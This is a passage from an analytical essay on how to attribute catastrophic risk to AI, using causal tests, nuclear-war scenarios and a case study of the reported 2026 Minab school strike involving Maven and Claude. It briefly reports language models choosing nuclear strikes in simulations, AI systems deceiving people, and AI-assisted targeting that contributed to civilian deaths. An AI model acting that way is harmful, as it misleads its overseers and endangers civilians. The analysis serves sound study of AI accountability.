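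Two causes can be added in only two orders. If AI comes first, it raises the risk by 2.5 points, from 0.5 to 3 percent, and nuclear weapons then add 5. If nuclear weapons come first, they add 1.5 points and AI then adds 6. The average is 4.25 points for AI and 3.25 for nuclear weapons. These sum to 7.5 points, and the remaining 0.5 of the 8 percent total is attributed to neither. In effect, the method splits the 3.5 points of overlap equally between the two causes.

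| Figure | AI | Nuclear weapons | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut from removing this cause alone | 6 | 5 | Deciding whether to remove it while the other remains |
| Cut after the other cause has gone | 2.5 | 1.5 | Deciding whether removing it is still worthwhile |
| Shapley value | 4.25 | 3.25 | Sharing a bill or dividing up a total |

If governments wanted the AI industry and the nuclear powers to pay into a disaster fund, Shapley values would be a sensible starting point for setting their contributions, but a poor guide to what governments should do about the risk. Derek Parfit's example of a rescue mission, retold in Philosophy Now, shows why. Four people can save a hundred lives, but only if all four join. One of them could instead go elsewhere and save fifty people alone. Each rescuer's equal share of the hundred, which is also their Shapley value, is 25, so saving the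 fifty looks better. But a rescuer who goes elsewhere for that reason leaves a hundred people to die.

A government could make the same mistake. Suppose it can afford either to remove AI or to run a programme that cuts the risk of an equally bad catastrophe by 5 points. If it relies on AI's Shapley value of 4.25 points, it will choose the programme, even though removing AI would cut risk by 6 points.

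Shapley values also depend on how the forecaster lists the causes. Suppose the forecaster replaces "AI" with "AI models" and "AI chips", and every AI catastrophe needs both. The 3.5 points of overlap now have three causes, so nuclear weapons get a third of them instead of half. The value for nuclear weapons falls from 3.25 to about 2.67 and the combined value for AI rises to about 4.83, although the risk itself hasn't changed. The same kind of weakness makes a limit on causal steps unworkable. A longer list also takes more work because the forecaster has to estimate the risk for every combination of causes, which means four estimates for two causes and 1,024 for ten.

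### How AI could contribute to a nuclear war

Much of the disagreement about AI and nuclear war concerns how the two risks overlap. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), an AI Frontiers article by the military analyst Peter W. Singer, makes the sceptical case. In widely reported simulations at King's College London, language models playing national leaders resorted to nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time. Singer thinks such studies miss the point, because no leader would hand AI the most important decision of their life or blindly follow its advice. In 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

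Yet Singer also writes that "AI is making it more likely that humans will start a nuclear war". He gives three mechanisms. The first is arms racing. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads, 16 percent of the American total of 3,700, but leaders may not feel safe with the same share of a rival's AI capability, especially if they fear that they could never catch up. The second is miscalculation, since AI systems make errors, deceive people and are hard for a rival to assess. The third is speed. AI helps some new missiles manoeuvre around sensors, so the other side detects them later, and a leader who once had 15 to 30 minutes to respond may have less than ten.

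Singer denies that AI will start such a war itself but accepts that it is what Ord calls a risk factor. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, likewise expects AI's main effect to be on how people think about escalation. A RAND Corporation researcher had already warned in a World Economic Forum article (2018) that people who expect to lose if they hesitate may get "itchier trigger fingers", which would make war more likely with humans still nominally in control.

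Singer is least convincing about false warnings. The leader in the missile-warning case never asks a machine whether to launch, and only needs to believe a report. The 2018 article also describes the 1983 case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose screen showed five missiles coming from the United States. His technicians could not find them on radar or by telescope. Petrov doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and reported the warning as a false alarm. An officer who had less time, or who was reading a fluent written assessment instead of looking at five dots, might not reason so well.

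Fast progress in AI could also make war more attractive to leaders who understand the situation perfectly. The political scientist James Fearon explains some wars by states' inability to make binding promises. If one country expects a rival to gain a decisive military lead within two years, it has little reason to trust the rival's promise not to use that lead, so it may prefer to fight now. Secret research makes this worse because neither side knows how far ahead the other is. AI might instead make war less likely, for example by helping inspectors verify a treaty. But suppose the risk of nuclear war is 1 percent, and AI is equally likely to divide it by ten or multiply it by ten. The expected risk is then the average of 0.1 and 10 percent, which is 5.05 percent, so someone with no idea whether AI will raise or lower the risk should still expect it to raise the risk on average.

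Matthijs Maas and co-authors examined military AI as a contributor to global catastrophe and were more worried about its use in and around nuclear weapons than about swarms of autonomous weapons. If they are right, banning AI from launch decisions will deal with only part of the overlap. In the example above, the ban might prevent 0.5 of the 3.5 points and leave the risk from the arms race, the false reports and the faster missiles.

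### Catastrophes that accumulate

A catastrophe may also have many AI causes, none of which looks serious by itself. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive hypothesis with an accumulative one. Under the decisive hypothesis, AI destroys humanity or its prospects in one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Ord thinks of catastrophe this way, as "a single decisive event". Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions such as disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and unemployment interact and weaken institutions over the years, until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse.

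Yes-or-no tests of causation work badly when causes overlap. Suppose a society starts with 100 units of resilience and collapses if a shock is larger than whatever it has left. Five AI disruptions each remove 10 units, and then a financial crisis delivers a shock of 65. The society has only 50 units left, so it collapses. If one of the disruptions had not happened, it would have had 60 units and still collapsed, so none of the five is a but-for cause, even though the society would have survived if none of them had happened. The financial crisis is a but-for cause, and journalists would probably blame the collapse on it.

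Chockler and Halpern's score does better. With two of the disruptions removed, the society would have had 70 units and survived, so each disruption is one change away from being critical and scores 1/2. AI as a whole scores 1, because without any of the disruptions the society would have had 100 units and survived easily. The financial crisis also scores 1. An assessor who looked at each disruption separately, or only at the final year, could conclude that AI had nothing to do with the collapse.

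The accumulative hypothesis makes it easy to attribute too much to AI. Social trust falls for many reasons, and a disruption belongs in the total only if AI made it worse than it would otherwise have been. If a government would have spread the same lies with human writers, AI is not the reason its citizens stopped trusting it. Defending the hypothesis therefore requires explaining what those years would have been like without AI, which is much harder than explaining how one night would have gone without a false report.

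### Compared with what?

Every figure so far depends on a baseline, the imagined world that the forecaster compares with this one. "Without AI" could describe several different baselines. The figures below are invented, and the world still has nuclear weapons in every baseline.

| Baseline | Risk in that world | AI's contribution to the 8% |
|---|---|---|
| AI research fails | 2% | 6 points |
| Governments agree to ban AI | 1% | 7 points |
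| The same AI arrives ten years later | 7% | 1 point |
| One company's model is missing | 7.99% | 0.01 points |

The first two baselines both lack AI, but governments that could agree on a worldwide ban would probably also be less likely to fight each other. Comparing the real world with one that has such a ban therefore credits the ban with some of the benefits of better diplomacy. A historian might still want the first figure, to say how much difference the technology made. A legislature deciding whether to slow AI down needs the third, and the 6 points are irrelevant unless it can make AI disappear. An engineer deciding whether to help build a particular model needs something like the fourth.

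AI companies have an obvious reason to prefer the fourth figure, which can be badly misleading. Suppose any one of five companies' models would be enough to produce all 6 points of added risk. Removing one company changes nothing, so each contributes 0 points and together they seem to contribute nothing. The contributions add up to far too little here, whereas for AI and nuclear weapons they added up to too much. Shapley values give each company 1.2 points. After a catastrophe that needed at least one of the models, Chockler and Halpern's score for each company would be 1/5. If a company claims "we made no difference", either figure is a better answer than 0. But if closing one company really would leave the risk unchanged, an employee choosing between jobs should take that into account.

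The baseline also has to include the catastrophes that AI prevents. Messmer (2025) argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that AI in early-warning systems could help prevent nuclear escalation, provided that people understand the risks better. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, return to their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as dangers. For example, an AI system could recognise a false alarm, as Petrov did, and perhaps do so faster.

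Suppose that 1 of the 2 points of risk in the world without AI comes from wars that AI would prevent. The 8 percent risk with AI then consists of 1 point that would have happened anyway and 7 that depend on AI. Since AI also prevents 1 point, the net increase is still 6. The earlier table of four probabilities would look the same if AI caused 6 points and prevented none. But if a catastrophe happens, the chance that it depended on AI is now 7/8, or 87.5 percent, instead of 75 percent. A government deciding whether to allow AI needs the net figure. A court hearing a claim about one ruined city should use the 87.5 percent if it has no better evidence, because the wars that AI prevented elsewhere are no defence to that claim.

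In 2026, people who built an online map of possible AI catastrophes had trouble with the same distinction. Their map is a tree of probabilities whose first fork separates AI-driven catastrophes from the rest. They debated the meaning of "AI-driven" several times and still found it hard to define precisely. Their rough test was AI's net effect, meaning whether it would add to the danger or reduce it, for example by helping to solve climate change. Suppose AI ends two dangerous arms races and then sends the false report that starts a nuclear war. AI may still have reduced the danger on balance, so the map could put the war on the branch for catastrophes that AI did not drive.

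Another fork in the tree is whether the AI system understands the danger it is creating. The tree's makers give the example of a simple missile detector with control over retaliation, which might not understand it. While drawing the tree, they noticed that they had been assuming a dangerous AI would want the disaster. They came to think that a disaster caused by a well-meaning system's mistake was significantly more likely than they had supposed.

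## Applying the tests to the Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in the south of the country. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military was using AI to help choose its targets, and people have argued since about whether AI caused the deaths. The toll is far below what most forecasters mean by a catastrophe, but the strike is still a useful case because an assessor has to apply the tests with important facts missing, whereas the facts were given in the missile-warning case.

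### The evidence about the strike

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) gives the lowest figure, which includes 120 children. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Egypt Independent relayed an Iranian state media count of 168 children and 14 adults. Several other reports give 168 as the total for children and adults together, so part of the gap may come from confusing the total with the number of children.

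There is strong evidence that the missiles were American. The UN mission found that a US airstrike hit the school with two cruise missiles. The Pentagon's preliminary inquiry also held the United States responsible, according to officials quoted in *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a New York Times report carried by the Oman Observer. President Trump has not accepted that the United States was responsible, telling reporters in the summer, "I don't think it was us" (Associated Press, in Iron Mountain Daily News, 2026).

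The school stood beside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been part of it. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder, an American intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and wrote a note about it, but the note never reached the people choosing targets. The preliminary inquiry found that officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, worked out the strike's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

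The AI system in question is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that combines intelligence from many sources and suggests targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials have said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran and help choose weapons. The evidence about its role at this site is thinner and comes from an EconoTimes summary of a Bloomberg investigation, which was based on unnamed people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said that Maven used a record that still labelled the school as a Guard Corps facility and recommended the site for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, an omission Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

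Maven also ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Nobody has shown publicly what Claude did with this target, if anything.

| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Military records describe the school as part of the base | Widely reported, from unnamed officials |
| Claude contributes to Maven's recommendation | Unknown |
| Maven recommends the site | Reported, from people involved in the internal review |
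| Officers produce coordinates, and nobody catches the error | Reported, from the preliminary findings |
| A commander approves the strike | Likely, but nobody has published who approved it or what they knew |
| American missiles hit the school | Well established, though the government has not formally accepted it |

The third and fourth steps may be in the wrong order. It could be that officers put the site on a target list months before the war and Maven only ranked it, or that Maven identified a site no officer had considered. The published accounts fit either version.

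The Pentagon could probably settle this, but it has been slow to publish its findings. It opened a formal investigation in March, and Central Command received the findings in April. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would limit Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until the findings came out, according to Amnesty International USA. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November to release them. O'Connor found that they were still unpublished on 26 November.

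### The companies and their critics

The obvious defence of Palantir is that its software worked properly. O'Connor reports that, according to former officials, the AI systems in the war largely performed as programmed and the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Their account is consistent with everything in the table. If Maven correctly processed a record that was wrong, it worked as its designers intended.

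Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). He added that the use did not break the company's rules in any case, because "a human made that final call, not Claude". Whether the use complied with Anthropic's policy is a separate question from whether Claude helped to cause the deaths, although people have sometimes treated the two as the same.

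The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War* asks why a company that objected to lethal autonomous weapons had its model inside a targeting platform at all. "Autonomous" is a poor description of a strike that people approved, if the reports are right. A better criticism is that approval may mean very little. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review each target, and that a design flaw can have outsized effects when software does so much of the work. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. (That is not the time anyone spent on each target, since planners prepare some in advance and several teams can work at once.)

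Others think AI has attracted too much attention. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials blamed people. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that the officials pointed to old data that humans had curated and fed into Maven.

### The but-for test and the time of day

The commanders are the easiest case, because the strike would presumably not have happened without their approval. The reviewers probably pass too, if we count omissions. The school had a website and years of online presence (The Business Standard, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*), so an ordinary search might have revealed the mistake. The outdated record passes as clearly as anything here, but the public argument is mostly about people other than those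 who kept it.

The usual question about Maven is whether a human team would have chosen the same target. It may well have, since it would have had the same record and the neighbouring base was an obvious target. Maven's defenders could therefore conclude that it made no difference.

That conclusion is too quick, because the outcome in question is the deaths, not the loss of the building. The missiles struck at around 10:45 a.m. on the first day of the war, with children in class, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Bloomberg's sources said Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. If slower planners had reached the site a week later, the school might have been empty, because few parents would send a child to a classroom beside a military base in the second week of an air war. Maven would then be a but-for cause of the deaths, even though humans would have destroyed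 the same building. But if planners had fixed the first day's targets long before the war, Maven's speed would have mattered much less.

Anthropic's position also depends on two unknowns: what Claude contributed and whether Maven would have made the same recommendation with another model. If Claude only tidied a report's wording, it is like the model that drafts a launch order an aide would otherwise have written. If Maven and a human team each nominated the site independently, neither nomination is a but-for cause, though both pass the NESS test.

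### Counting the steps

Suppose a rule counts only the last three steps before the deaths. In one description, Anthropic supplies a model, Maven recommends the site, officers review it and produce coordinates, a commander approves the strike, and a crew launches the missiles. The last three steps are the review, the approval and the launch, so the rule excludes both Maven and Anthropic.

In a shorter description, Anthropic supplied a model, Maven recommended the school and the military bombed it. This version puts both companies' products within the limit but leaves out the reviewers. The Pentagon could publish every document it has and still not show which count is right.

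### Whether a human decision ends the tracing

David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. This was his own assessment, but nothing published contradicts it. If he is right, a rule that always stopped tracing causes at the last human decision would clear Maven and Anthropic.

Hart and Honoré's rule requires the later act to be informed as well as free and deliberate. On the reported facts, whoever approved the strike thought the building belonged to the Guard Corps. That person resembles the leader who believes the false report in the missile-warning case, so the tracing continues past the approval to the reviewers, the software and the stale record.

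Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the UN mission concluded that the US "intentionally targeted a school building". He is describing the mission's rejection of the idea that missiles aimed at the base went astray. US forces could have aimed at the building on purpose while being wrong about what it was. The mission also found that they had acted recklessly, according to *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters story published by Ynet. Recklessness suggests a failure to check more than a wish to kill children.

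The strike's legal classification is also uncertain. EconoTimes reports the war crime as "making a civilian object the object of an attack", while *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) quotes a paragraph that describes it as an indiscriminate attack. The United States had not answered the mission's requests for information, so the mission could say little about what any individual officer knew.

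It is not known whether the person who approved the strike had been warned that the site was a school, and the answer could reverse the verdict. O'Connor cites press reports of "ignored warnings". If that person received a warning, believed it and went ahead, the approval was informed and the tracing would normally stop there. If the only warning was the analyst's unread note from 2019, the approval was uninformed and the software is still a candidate cause.

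### What the precautions were for

Harm within the risk gives the firmest answer for the people in the chain of command. The main reason to check a target is that it might be full of civilians. If the reviewers or commanders skipped a check they should have made, these deaths are the kind of harm the check was meant to prevent. The test doesn't settle how much blame any reviewer deserves, which may be little if someone else had cut the staff and set the pace.

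Before attributing the strike to the suppliers, we have to find something careless that they did. Building a targeting system that showed a ten-year-old record with the same confidence as last week's would plausibly count, but nobody has reported how Maven displayed the age of the Minab record. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent such harm and so do not get them. Palantir could say that it built what the military ordered. The military would then share the fault, but I doubt this would excuse a supplier that knew what harm the omission might cause.

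Amodei's defence is weakest under this test. Anthropic relies on a human to make the final decision, and the obvious reason to want one is that a person might catch a mistaken target. A strike in which the person fails to catch the mistake is therefore the harm that the safeguard exists to prevent. If Anthropic knew, or should have known, that reviewers would have only moments to decide, the human's presence is a poor defence. If it had good reason to expect careful review, it may not have been careless, in which case the test would not hold it responsible.

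### Whether AI made such a strike more likely

AI can raise the number of mistaken strikes even when it lowers the error rate. Suppose planners without Maven would have hit 200 sites on the first day and misidentified 1 in 500, for an expected 0.4 mistakes. With Maven, they hit 1,000 sites and misidentify 1 in 1,000, so the expected number of mistakes rises to 1. The Semafor article makes a similar point about automation producing errors at scale.

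Maven may not have halved the error rate. Livingstone cites Pentagon data, first reported in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. But those figures measure image recognition, and the reported mistake at Minab came from an old record, so they are weak evidence about this strike. Humans also make deadly mistakes unaided. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and later investigations blamed human error.

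This evidence concerns the campaign as a whole. Maven's role in the school strike depends on when the site first went onto a target list. If officers had already scheduled it for the first morning before Maven processed it, Maven raised the chance of the strike only to the extent that staff checked targets less carefully once the software had endorsed them. GZERO Media calls this tendency automation bias.

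The table gives a verdict for each party, followed by the fact most likely to change it.

| Test | Maven | Anthropic | Reviewers | Commanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | Unclear. Would planners without it have hit the school while children were there? | Unclear. Did Claude affect the recommendation? | Probably a cause. Would a normal check have exposed the error? | A cause. Would someone else have approved the strike? |
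| Last three steps | In or out, depending on the description. No fact would settle it. | In or out, depending on the description. No fact would settle it. | In, if the description mentions them. No fact would settle it. | In. No likely fact would change this. |
| Free and informed later act | Still a candidate. Did whoever approved the strike know it was a school? | Still a candidate if Claude contributed. Did whoever approved the strike know? | Still candidates. Did they warn the commanders? | Tracing does not stop here. Did a warning reach them? |
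| Harm within the risk | Within the risk, if the design was careless. Did it show the record's age? | Within the risk, if supplying Claude was careless. What did Anthropic know about review times? | Within the risk, if they skipped a check. Did they have time to make it? | Within the risk, if they approved too readily. What had they been told about the checks? |
| Probability raising | Probably raised it. When did the site join a target list? | Unknown. Would another model have done the same work? | Raised it, if they skipped a check. What checks were normal? | Raised it. No likely fact would change this. |

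### Disagreements that the facts would not settle

Much of the public argument is about facts. In March it was reasonable to doubt that AI was involved in targeting the school, and GZERO Media warned that people were blaming AI without evidence that anyone had used it. Bloomberg's later report makes that doubt harder to sustain, but it relies on unnamed sources. Maven's logs and the history of the target file would probably show whether officers used Maven's recommendation. It is harder to establish whether a human team would have chosen the school without Maven, because no log records what people would have done. Investigators could give the old records to a new team of planners and see what they picked, and when.

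Some of the disagreement is about which causes to emphasize rather than what happened. The officials who blamed humans said that people had fed old data into Maven. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had recommended the school from an old record, and that people trusted it too much. Both accounts could describe the same events. The officials focused on the people who supplied the bad data, while Bloomberg's sources described what the software and its users did with it.

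The loosest rule in use belongs to an automated monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Its entry *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026) classified the strike as an AI incident despite uncertainty about how anyone had used Claude. The monitor's text is AI-generated, and the OECD does not present it as an official view. Reported involvement is a sensible reason to list an event for investigation, but not to say that a model caused 120 deaths.

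Suppose the Pentagon publishes everything, and the records show that Maven recommended the school from the old record and that Claude wrote the summary that persuaded a reviewer, who had two minutes and no access to the 2019 note. They also show that the commander believed the building was military, and that without Maven, planners would have bombed it nine days later, when it was empty.

On these facts, the but-for test clearly makes Maven a cause of the deaths but not of the building's eventual destruction. Petraeus and Feldstein could accept them all and still disagree about whether a rushed, mistaken approval is enough to make the strike a human act. Palantir and its critics could still disagree about whether a supplier owes the people under the missiles anything beyond what its customer asked for. An engineer trying to prevent a similar strike would probably start with the record, since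 it would have misled a human team too. A forecaster asked how many deaths AI had caused would have to decide whether honest reliance on a bad recommendation counts. The Metaculus question about AI malfunctions that kill at least 100 people would probably leave these deaths out, because it excludes harm caused by human negligence.
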